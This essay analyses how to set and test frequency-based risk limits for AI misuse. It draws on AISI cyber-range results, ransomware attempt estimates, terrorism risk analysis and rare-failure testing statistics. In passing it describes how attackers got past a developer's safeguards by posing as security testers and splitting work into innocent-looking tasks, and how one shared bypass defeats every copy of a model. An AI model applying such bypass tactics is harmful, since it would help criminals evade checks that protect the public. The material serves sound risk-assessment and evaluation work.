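By December, The Last Ones was out of date as a test. It is a small, weakly defended network, whereas Zero Energy has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's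 hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), so the five-hour run must have been a fast one.

These results don't translate directly into a success rate against real companies. Zorz, citing AISI's technical report, notes that no human defenders were watching, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models better access than AISI had intended. The network also lacked the cloud services that most organizations have. AISI switched off the models' safeguards too, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public deployment. The test is comparable to calculating the force of a ship's impact without accounting for the dolphins that protect the bridge.

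Even so, the December results cast doubt on parts of the July estimate that it treated as minor. The estimate assumed that only 1% of new attempts against hardened organizations would succeed. If AI raised this to 20%, the rate assumed for existing attackers, that row would grow from $0.06 billion to $1.25 billion a year, which alone exceeds the estimate's limit. The estimate also assumed just 125 such attempts a year. At $168 per attack, skilled labor no longer limits the number, and the July estimate includes a warning that attempts might come to depend on what AI can do rather than on how many criminals there are.

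An AI calculation would need a new capability figure for each model, and sometimes for each version, because the threat can change in kind within months. The bridge code's base rate for ships is old and may be inaccurate, but the threat from ships has changed more slowly.

Downloadable models match the abilities of closed models after a delay, and that delay has shrunk. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this lag does not predict how soon downloadable models will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview. If a similar lag held, an ability that vetting keeps from most criminals today would be available to all of them within a year.

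Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer should have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completes The Last Ones at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget. This rule is based on capability rather than expected harm, and they write that it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson), the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky run would trigger it.

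### Why there is no number for biological misuse

Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons but stopped before calculating a figure. For cybercrime, they could compare their assumptions with breach reports and test results. For biology, none of the three inputs can be checked against a historical record. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in the modern era that they treat the number as effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often an attacker completes every stage, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

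Experts can still estimate the chance of success at each of six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply them. The answer depends on how they draw the chain. Suppose that one stage has a 10% chance of success by a single route. If an attacker could use any of three independent routes with the same chance, the stage would have a success rate of

1 − 0.9³ = 0.27

which almost triples the result for the whole chain. The authors leave open whether the alternative routes are real enough to count.

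Tests of AI models don't settle it either. Models already score near the maximum on questions about planning, so further gains there can't raise the total much. The physical stages matter more, and the last of them, delivery, has no test. A 2024 study by the research organization RAND found no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans from teams with a language model and those from teams with only the internet. Anthropic later found that its models improved people's scores on written protocols by factors of 1.82 and then 1.97, but judged the next model slightly less helpful. These trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals.

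The paper describes what a rule could look like if experts supplied the missing estimates. It might apply, for example, when a model doubles the chance of a successful attack, with most of the increase coming from the physical stages. The paper is right not to invent these estimates. The drafters of the bridge code could borrow figures from collisions between ships, but there is no similar kind of accident to borrow from for biological attacks.

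### Expected harm and the frequency of one event

The cybercrime figures can also answer the question that a bridge engineer would ask, which is how often the defined event happens. Leaving out the last column of the table's multiplication gives the number of added successes instead of their cost. Public access to the model adds about 2.36 million successful attacks a year, and 1.92 million of them are phishing. Only the last two rows have an average harm above $1 billion. Together they add

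60 × 0.02 × 0.002 + 12 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.0026

incidents a year, or about one in 380 years. The same model, with the same inputs, is therefore 68 times over the limit when $1 billion means annual harm, but adds an incident from these two rows less than once in three centuries.

Expected annual harm hides this difference because it counts many small losses the same as one large loss with the same total. It can also hide a serious change in risk. If a new model made a national-scale compromise 100 times more likely than the table assumes, the added frequency would rise from once in about 4,200 years to once in 42 years, which any government would want to know. Expected harm would rise by $0.24 billion, or less than 0.4%, far too little to notice given the uncertainty about phishing.

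Event counts also make the assumptions easier to check than the $500 billion sum does. The baseline without AI implies 7.2 incidents a year in the last two rows, including a $10 billion compromise every ten months. In 2018 the White House called the NotPetya malware, which did about $10 billion in damage, the most costly cyberattack in history. The counts in those two rows are therefore probably too high.

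Measuring frequency also has limitations. A limit on incidents above $1 billion would exclude nearly all of the $67.9 billion in the study, even though victims of phishing and fraud lose real money. It would count a $1 billion incident and a $10 billion one equally, just as an AF counts every collapse equally. It would also omit two $900 million thefts by the same attacker unless the definition grouped them.

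The two measures are parts of the same curve. Let F(h) be the expected number of incidents per year that do more than h dollars of harm. Expected annual harm is the whole area under that curve:

expected annual harm = ∫ F(h) dh, from zero upward

A frequency target limits the height of the curve at one point. A regulator could set limits at several points, such as $1 million, $100 million and $1 billion, to cover both mass fraud and rare disasters.

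Drawing the curve, however, requires knowing how much harm varies between incidents, and the study gives only averages. Attacks through suppliers, for example, average $500 million each, and the model adds 0.35 of them a year. If one in ten exceeded $1 billion, they would add 0.035 incidents of that size a year, or about one every 29 years. That is about 13 times as many as the two rows that looked most dangerous.

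## Estimating how often people will try to misuse a system

Bridge engineers can use this year's ship traffic and accident rate to estimate next year's risk, because strengthening a pier changes neither. The number of attempts to misuse an AI system next year is harder to predict, because it depends partly on what the developer does this year and what attackers learn about it.

Even a complete record of past attempts is hard to interpret. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success is above a certain level. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance varies evenly between 0 and 100% from day to day. Someone who attacks on every day above 50% makes about 183 attempts a year and succeeds in 75% of them, while someone who waits for 90% makes about 37 and succeeds in 95%. The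 number of attempts differs by a factor of five even though the defenses are the same. People who attack AI models lose little by waiting, since they can try a prompt on a spare account before using it for anything serious.

### The objection from terrorism research

Security analysts argued about this problem long before chatbots existed. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Department of Homeland Security considered game theory and several other methods for assessing terrorism. Probabilistic risk analysis became its main approach, according to Detlof von Winterfeldt of the University of Southern California, who spoke at a seminar covered by The Regulatory Review. Analysts using this method trace a chain of events from a starting point and assign each branch a probability. Engineers first used it for accidents at nuclear reactors. For terrorism, analysts commonly multiply the probability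 of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences, much like the formula for expected annual harm.

Louis Anthony Cox criticized that formula in 2008, partly because it ignores links between the three factors. In the same year, a National Research Council committee reviewing the department's bioterrorism assessment objected to treating terrorists' decisions as chance events. A second committee, in 2010, found the department's terrorism methods not yet good enough to support its decisions. The argument that Cox and Gerald Brown published in 2011 has four steps:

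1. The formula needs a probability of attack, which the defender estimates before deciding what to protect.
2. Attackers decide where to strike on the basis of their own information. This can include research on the targets and anything they have learned about the defender's assessment.
3. The defender lacks some of that information, so even unbiased and well-calibrated experts may arrive at a different probability from the one that attackers act on.
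4. When the defender spends money according to the estimate, attackers can respond by changing their plans, and the estimate is no longer true.

The defender can therefore end up protecting the wrong target. In one of the article's examples, experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The attacker chooses the third, so the attacks that the experts called most likely never happen. Another attacker, unsure what will work, copies whatever the experts ranked first, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

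Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who has two plans, A and B, but the resources for only one. Both sides know that A has a 30% chance of success and B has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. In a simple analysis, the attacker chooses B, so the defender should protect only against B. But the best defense changes if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. The table extends the article's example to three assumptions about what the attacker can research.

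| Defense | Expected deaths if the attacker can research neither plan | Only B | Both plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split between them | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which column applies can choose the row with the least bad worst case, which is to split the money. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimization. It requires a list of what the attacker might know, but no single probability of attack.

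I disagree with their conclusion that the last column is the safest for the defender. They reason that an attacker who learns that neither plan would work doesn't attack, which cuts the chance of an attack to 72%. But every attack in that column succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is also 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can research nothing. Better information leads to fewer attempts but more successful attacks.

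Past data can also mislead a defender who doesn't know who carried out each attack. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of successful attacks.

| Attackers | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both groups, but A looks more dangerous in the bottom row because the elite attackers have mostly been using it. A defender who sees only that row will think that A is four times as likely to succeed as B, and will strengthen the defenses against A. If the elite attackers all moved to B and kept the same success rates, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%. An AI developer's logs have a similar weakness, because they mix bored teenagers with professionals, and the developer can't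 tell from most accounts which is which.

### Can a defender predict an attacker?

Barry Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three colleagues had defended the department's approach in 2010. They argued that every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, and that terrorism is no different in this respect from earthquakes or machinery. They also thought intelligence analysts could account for what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack.

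In a separate answer, Brown and Cox wrote that this could be worse than useless when attackers know things the analysts do not. They argued that if the attacker can tell apart two situations that look the same to the defender, the defender may have no way to derive the attacker's probabilities.

This goes too far, because hidden information is not unique to attackers. Bridge engineers could not see the loose wire on the Dali, yet they still estimate how often ships go off course. Attackers are different because they respond to the defense. Brown and Cox's own example also uses probabilities throughout. They get their better answer by working out how likely the attacker is to choose each plan after doing the research, and they accept that defenders can model this with decision trees or game trees. The example gives strong reason to reject a fixed probability of attack, but much less reason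 to reject probabilities altogether.

Adversarial risk analysis, which statisticians developed at about the same time, is meant to address the objection. The defender models the attacker's decision from the attacker's point of view, including the attacker's goals, resources, information and the defenses the attacker can see. The defender is unsure about most of these, so each gets a range of values. A computer then draws values from the ranges thousands of times, finds the attacker's best choice each time, and counts how often each target is chosen. These counts give the attack probabilities, which change when the defender changes the defenses and runs the model again.

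The results can only be as good as the description of the attacker. Brown and Cox cite research on political forecasting in which experts did slightly worse than random guessing at predicting what leaders and combatants would do. That is a good reason to distrust a predicted frequency for a rare attack by a foreign state, but less reason to distrust predictions about fraud, where many criminals share a simple motive and there is a long record of past cases.

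### When attempts move to another system

Setting a frequency target for each system creates a separate difficulty, because attackers may move from a well-defended system to a weaker one. This is called displacement. Suppose two companies, A and B, run similar chatbots. Each faces 100 attempts a year, of which 2% succeed, so each has two misuse failures a year and the total is four. Company A then improves its safeguards until only 0.5% of attempts succeed. The new total depends on whether A's attackers move to B.

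| What A's attackers do | Failures at A | Failures at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| All give up | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Half give up, half move to B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All move to B | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the limit were one failure a year for each system, A would meet it in every row. In the last row the public is no safer than before, and B's failure frequency has doubled although its safeguards are the same. If B's safeguards had been weaker and let through 3% of attempts, the total would have risen from five to six.

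Company A can't use its own logs to tell the last three rows apart, because the attempts stop in all three. Company B might notice an increase but wouldn't know where it came from. Someone would have to combine both companies' records to find out whether A's new safeguards had prevented any harm.

Bridges don't have this problem, because an artificial island around one bridge doesn't send stray ships to the next one. Every bridge that meets its limit therefore lowers the national total. For AI misuse, a limit on each system works much better if all systems have to meet it. If both companies cut the success rate of misuse attempts to 0.5%, the total is one failure a year, however the 200 attempts are divided between them. But a company that isn't bound by the limit can attract the attempts that the others have turned away.

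### Specifying the attacker instead

Security engineers often specify an attacker that a system must withstand instead of estimating how often such an attacker will appear. Operators of American nuclear power plants, for example, must defend them against a "design basis threat". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule describes well-trained, dedicated attackers with automatic weapons, vehicles and possibly help from an insider, but it gives no frequency for these attacks, such as one in 10,000 years. The size of the force and other details are secret. Mock attackers test the guards in regular exercises.

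The international standard for industrial control systems, IEC 62443, has four security levels. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks by people with simple means and few resources. Level 3 covers attackers with moderate resources and specialized skills, and level 4 covers those with extensive resources and strong motivation. A plant's owner chooses a level for each part of the system according to the harm a successful attack could cause.

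RAND has a similar scale for cyberattacks, with five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). An OC1 operation is the work of an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. An OC3 operation involves about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to $1 million and existing attack infrastructure. OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

A developer could describe its safeguards in these terms, for example by claiming that they would withstand an OC3 group for three months. Testers could check that claim by hiring ten professionals for that long, but they have no comparable way to check an estimate of 0.001 attacks a year.

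The method still relies on an unstated judgment about frequency. Regulators who require plants to repel a small armed group, but not an army with tanks, have decided that the army is too unlikely to plan for, or is someone else's responsibility. An attacker level also can't be used alone to predict how much harm to expect. Two chatbots that withstand the same level of attacker could have very different numbers of misuse failures if one has a hundred times as many users. To decide how urgently to repair a system that fails its test, the owner still needs some idea of how often real attackers will try.

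### Nine experts and a ransomware estimate

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, is one of the most detailed efforts to estimate how often people will try to misuse AI. It models nine types of attack, from amateurs diverting invoice payments to a state stealing missile designs. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success. The product of the first two is the total number of attempts per year.

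The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, the experts estimated how the factors would change if criminals had AI models that could solve particular hacking problems. They discussed their estimates in a workshop and then estimated again. With ten factors and five levels of ability, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. This was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds.

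The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI became more capable. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower.

This suggests that the number of attempts is harder to estimate than the chance of success, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. As the study points out, a probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far experts can disagree about it. An attack also has many steps, and small disagreements about each one multiply. In the simulated experts' estimates for the AI of late 2025, the high end of the range was 16 times the low end for the number of attackers, 8 times for attempts per attacker, and 34 times for the chance that a whole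 attack succeeds. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total when the researchers tested them.

The starting figures for the ransomware scenario, before any help from AI, show how such an estimate comes together:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

To get the ten groups, the researchers started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of ten professionals. They then assumed that 40% of those groups attack small firms, that 40% of the groups attacking small firms both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups doing both break in through software flaws. They put the plausible range at 1 to 40 groups.

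The researchers had three estimates of how many attacks each group attempts a year. The hours a ten-person team can work suggest 150, and records of successful attacks suggest 350. The third estimate, 400, is the number a group would need for one ransom a month, which the researchers thought would keep its members motivated. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. The total ranges from 75 attempts a year, if the number of groups and the attempts per group are both at the low end, to 20,000 if both are at the high end. With the same chance of success and harm per attack, the expected harm ranges from about $4 million to about $1 billion. Both numbers are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once, but the range is still strikingly wide for a type of crime that police and security firms have followed for years.

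The definition of an attempt matters even more. One source the study consulted counted 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. That is about 450 attempts per day for each of the 3,000 or so people the study assumes are in the ransomware business. The source probably counted every phishing email or automated scan, whereas the study counts only attempts to break into a particular firm through a known flaw. Either definition works if the success rate uses the same one. Multiplying the source's 493 million attempts by the study's 6.4% success rate and $0.8 million of harm per successful attack would mix the two definitions and give an absurd total of $25 trillion a year.

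Even careful estimates of ransomware attempts disagree. The study's figures amount to about 20 attempts a year for each person in a ransomware group, or 60,000 for 3,000 people. Anterola and colleagues assumed 550,000 attempts a year on small and large firms together, about nine times as many.

AI makes a modest difference by comparison. With the models of late 2025, the simulated experts' most likely values were 12 groups and 215 attempts each, or about 2,600 attempts a year instead of 2,000. With AI that could solve every problem in the two hacking benchmarks used, the figure was about 4,400. Murray and colleagues assume that criminals have full access to the models' abilities, and they leave out safeguards and defenders' reactions, so their study can't show how many attempts a better safeguard would deter or displace. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

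### Counting successes

Two of the three estimates of attempts depend on an assumed success rate. Failed attacks rarely leave a public record, so the researchers estimated attempts by dividing the number of successful attacks by a success rate of about 10%. The model then multiplies attempts by a success rate to get back to successes. A frequency target limits system failures, so if there are enough of them to count, there is no need to estimate attempts.

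Common crimes provide plenty of events to count. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024. If these were independent events, chance alone would change a total of that size by only about 0.1% from one year to the next, so a rise of even 5% would need another explanation. A national total also avoids the problem of displacement, because a criminal who gives up on one victim and robs another still appears in the count.

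Counts of successful attacks can also help identify poor estimates of attempts. According to a source cited by Murray and colleagues, there were about 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first quarter of 2025, a rate of about 10,000 a year. The estimate by Anterola and colleagues implies that public access to one strong model would add 18,000 successful ransomware attacks a year. An estimate that one model would almost triple the known total needs better support than the assumptions Anterola and colleagues made, even though many victims don't report attacks and the true number could be much higher than 10,000.

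These statistics are less stable than their size suggests. The number of active ransomware groups rose from 68 to 95 in a year, and one survey found that the average ransom payment had halved in the year to 2025. Surveys also record only what victims notice. In a British government survey from 2025, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the past 12 months. The share had fallen because fewer small firms had identified phishing attacks. Criminals may have sent fewer phishing emails, or they may have written more convincing ones.

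For a developer, the biggest gap in crime statistics is that complaints seldom show whether the criminal used AI, let alone which model. The statistics could therefore support a limit on, say, all ransomware attacks in a country, but not on the attacks that a particular company's model makes possible.

### What developers can see

Developers who run their own models have information that the police lack, because their logs include failed attempts at misuse and link them to accounts. Nobody has such a complete record of near misses for accidental ship strikes.

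So far, developers have mostly published cases instead of rates. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. This is about two a month, but one network can make thousands of attempts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding tool against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Google's security teams hold data on real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Researchers have used these data to sort attacks into types, and Murray and colleagues list the data among the private sources that could improve their estimates.

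This evidence does not show how often people attempt misuse. The published cases include only those that a company detected and chose to describe, with no figure for how many it missed. The attackers in Anthropic's case told the model that they worked for a security firm and were testing defenses, and they divided the work into small tasks that an honest customer could have requested. A developer also cannot follow an attempt after the user leaves with the answer, so it may never find out whether a phishing email worked or a piece of code did any damage.

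A developer could estimate how many misuse attempts it misses with a method biologists use to count fish. It would search the same month of logs in two independent ways, such as an automatic filter and a human review of a random sample of accounts, with the review's results scaled up to all accounts. Suppose the filter finds 800 attempts, the review finds 500, and 200 are on both lists. The filter has then caught 40% of the attempts found by the review. If it catches the same share of all attempts, the total is 800 / 0.4 = 2,000, and 900 of them are on neither list.

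The calculation assumes that an attempt missed by one method is no more likely than others to be missed by the second. Skilled attackers violate this assumption, because a request that looks innocent enough to pass a filter will often look innocent to a person too. The true total is then above 2,000, and the most capable people make a disproportionate share of the missing attempts. A developer could learn more about these people by paying professionals to misuse the model secretly and counting how many of them its staff catch. That would measure detection for one kind of skilled attacker, but not how many real ones there are.

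## Showing by tests that safeguards rarely fail

A developer who knew exactly how many misuse attempts to expect would still have to show that few enough of them succeed. Dividing the yearly target by the expected number of attempts gives the highest acceptable failure rate per attempt. If people make 100,000 attempts a year and the target allows one success, the safeguards can fail at most once in 100,000 attempts. If the target were as strict as the one for critical bridges, 0.0001 a year, the safeguards could fail at most once in a billion attempts.

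### The rule of three

Suppose testers make n attempts to get past a safeguard. Each attempt has the same chance p of getting through, and no attempt affects another. The chance that none gets through is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean result like this, the testers can reject any value of p that would have made it very unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%. The largest value they can't reject is the one for which

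(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, testers need about 300,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. To show that it is below one in a billion, they need about three billion.

As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, 95% confidence in this bound means that if the true rate were above it, the chance of a clean test would be at most 5%. The chance that the safeguard meets the target may differ from 95%, because it also depends on how good the safeguard was likely to be before anyone tested it.

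An adequate safeguard can also easily fail this test. One that fails on average exactly once in 100,000 attempts has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 2.8 million attempts. Testers can allow one failure, but then they need about 474,000 attempts to support the same claim.

### What small tests can show

Most tests of AI models are far smaller. In AISI's trials, for example, GPT-5.5 took over the simulated network The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of success rates consistent with such a result. Its lower end is the rate at which two or more successes in ten would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which two or fewer would:

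1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, so p = 0.025

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸ = 0.025, so p = 0.556

The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.56, a factor of 22. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but not how reliably. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when harmful outputs are rare, testers usually see none, which leaves the lower end of the interval at zero.

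AdvBench, a common set of harmful prompts, has 520 entries. If a model refused all of them, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.58%, which still allows about 580 failures in 100,000 attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the value of such a result by how far it should shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. Shifting the odds tenfold between 1% and 0.5% takes 458 prompts without a failure, so AdvBench is large enough. Between 0.1% and 0.05%, all 520 prompts shift the odds by a factor of only about 1.3. By the same formula, shifting the odds between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 by a factor of two would take about 139,000 prompts without a failure. Kaur compared eight test suites with this standard and found them adequate for common harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic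 ones.

One skilled attack can provide as much evidence about a safeguard as thousands of prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break a bad safeguard 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails once, that is as strong evidence that the safeguard is good as about 4,400 prompts without a failure are that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the campaign would break good and bad safeguards equally often, its failure provides no evidence. The percentages are invented, and to measure them testers would have to run the same campaign against safeguards they already knew to be good or bad. Even then, they would learn which kind of safeguard they had, but not how many of next year's attempts would get through.

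### The limit that software engineers reached

Aviation engineers faced the problem of testing for one-in-a-billion failures when computers began to fly airliners. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a program that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single failure would take 10 billion hours of testing to appear, which is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

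Fixing faults as tests find them doesn't shorten testing much, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. For six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Redundancy would make very low failure rates easier to show by testing if the redundant programs failed independently. If three teams write the same program separately and the majority answer wins, the system fails only when at least two versions go wrong on the same input. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, the system fails on about three in a trillion, and testers only have to establish the one-in-a-million rate. But testing can't show that the versions are independent at such low rates, because joint failures are too rare to observe. They were common enough to observe in an experiment by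 John Knight and Nancy Leveson, where 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent programs would have.

AI developers combine safeguards in a similar way. Suppose that refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers each let through 1% of attempts. One attempt in a million gets past all three if they fail independently, but one in 100 does if they all let through the same attempts. Testers could rule out the one-in-100 rate with a few hundred attempts on the whole system, if all were blocked, but they would need about three million to confirm the one-in-a-million rate.

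Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a clean test. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of failing before it has run for as long again. By the same rule, 300,000 attempts without a failure leave a 25% chance of at least one failure in the next 100,000. If 100,000 attempts are made each year, that risk is low enough for a target of one success a year, but it is 2,500 times the yearly chance of collapse that the bridge code allows for a critical bridge.

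Bridge engineers can also overbuild, because a pier that can withstand a 100,000-ton ship can withstand a smaller one at the same speed. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has no comparable measure of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events that aren't obvious. A safeguard that stops an elaborate attack may still let a simple one through.

### What has changed since 1993

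Reviewing the problem 18 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made extensive simulated testing feasible, and that other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the program that judges the results does so correctly. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

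Judging the results is a particular problem when testing AI. A program can send a chatbot 300,000 requests, but few developers would pay people to read all the answers, so another model often grades them. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, a test that finds no failures supports only a maximum failure rate twice as high, and testers need 600,000 attempts to make up for this. Someone also has to check every answer the grader flags. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will raise about 30 false alarms in 300,000 attempts, compared with about three real failures at the target rate.

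Conservative Bayesian inference uses what engineers already believe about a failure rate, but doesn't require a probability for every possible rate, as a full Bayesian calculation does. An assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below some level. The method then finds the set of probabilities that fits this belief and is least favorable to the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies this method to self-driving cars.

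Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in a million attempts, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100,000. In the least favorable case, there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly one in a million and a 20% chance that it is just above one in 100,000. After n clean attempts, the assessor's confidence is

0.8e^(−n/1,000,000) / (0.8e^(−n/1,000,000) + 0.2e^(−n/100,000))

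which reaches 95% at about 173,000 attempts. An assessor who started with only 50% confidence would need 327,000, more than under the rule of three. Prior knowledge therefore saves some testing, but not orders of magnitude, and 80% confidence in a one-in-a-million rate would itself need good evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended this kind of reasoning to the chance that software will run without failure in the future.

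### When one bypass works for everyone

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent and that testers behave like attackers. Neither assumption holds for misuse. A tester often works through a list of requests and moves on, whereas an attacker keeps repeating the requests that work and drops the rest.

Two safeguards can have the same failure rate in a test and be very different in use. One might give every request a one in 100,000 chance of getting through, while the other always lets through the same one request in 100,000 and blocks the rest. A tester who tries each request once can't tell them apart. But anyone who finds a request that defeats the second safeguard can reuse it or post it online.

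The biggest difference from bridges is that one bypass can work on every copy of a hosted model until the developer closes it, because the copies have the same weights and usually the same safeguards. A fault on one ship, such as the loose wire that cut the Dali's power, does not disable the other ships in the harbor.

The table shows what this does to a service that faces 100,000 attempts a year and has an average of one success a year.

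| How successes happen | Years with none | Years with 1 to 9 | Years with 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt succeeds or fails independently | 37% | 63% | 1 in 9 million |
| Half the average from independent attempts, half from a 0.5% yearly chance of a bypass that gives 100 successes | 60% | 39% | 0.5% |
| A 1% yearly chance of a bypass that gives 100 successes | 99% | none | 1% |
| A 0.1% yearly chance of a bypass that gives 1,000 successes | 99.9% | none | 0.1% |

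At 100,000 attempts a year, a bypass that always works succeeds 100 times in about nine hours and 1,000 times in less than four days. The difference between the last two rows therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer reacts.

A good record is also much weaker evidence when attackers can share a bypass. If successes were independent, a service with an average of one a year would have almost no chance (0.005%) of getting through a decade without any. If the same average came from a shared bypass with a 1% chance of being discovered each year, the service would have a 90% chance. Running more test prompts doesn't solve this, because the risk depends on how often someone discovers a bypass. By the rule of three, showing that the chance is below 1% a year would take 300 years without a discovery.

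Statisticians can allow for some dependence between tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adapts conservative Bayesian inference to cases where one failure makes the next more or less likely. This helps when the dependence is present during testing, but not when it begins after release because someone has published a method for getting past the safeguards.

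Developers can also make up for attackers' greater numbers and patience by giving testers an advantage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving testers full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening the safeguards' settings during the test. Either change makes a test that finds no failures more convincing, but it doesn't produce a yearly failure rate, because nobody knows how many ordinary attackers one well-informed tester is equivalent to. The paper says that relating such tests to overall risk needs more research.

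### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A model's answers vary, so the same request might produce a harmful answer only once in 1,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this variation to learn more from each test. They measured how likely each request was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so, and looked at the requests most likely to produce one, because these account for much of the risk.

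A larger sample of requests contains some that are more likely to succeed, and the researchers found that the highest chances of success usually follow a regular pattern. Let Q(n) be the chance of success that one request in n meets or exceeds. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln Q(n) falls by about the same proportion.

As an illustration, suppose that one request in 100 has at least a one in 10,000 chance of working, and one in 1,000 has at least a one in 1,000 chance. Between these two levels, −ln Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a quarter. Two more falls of a quarter bring it to 3.89 at n = 100,000, and

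e^(−3.89) = 0.02

If the worst of 1,000 test requests worked once in 1,000 tries, the predicted rate for the worst of 100,000 requests would therefore be once in 50 tries.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on several Claude models, using requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But over all the sample sizes they tried, the average error for the worst request was a factor of about 50, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time. When they used 1,000 requests to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in a whole deployment, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

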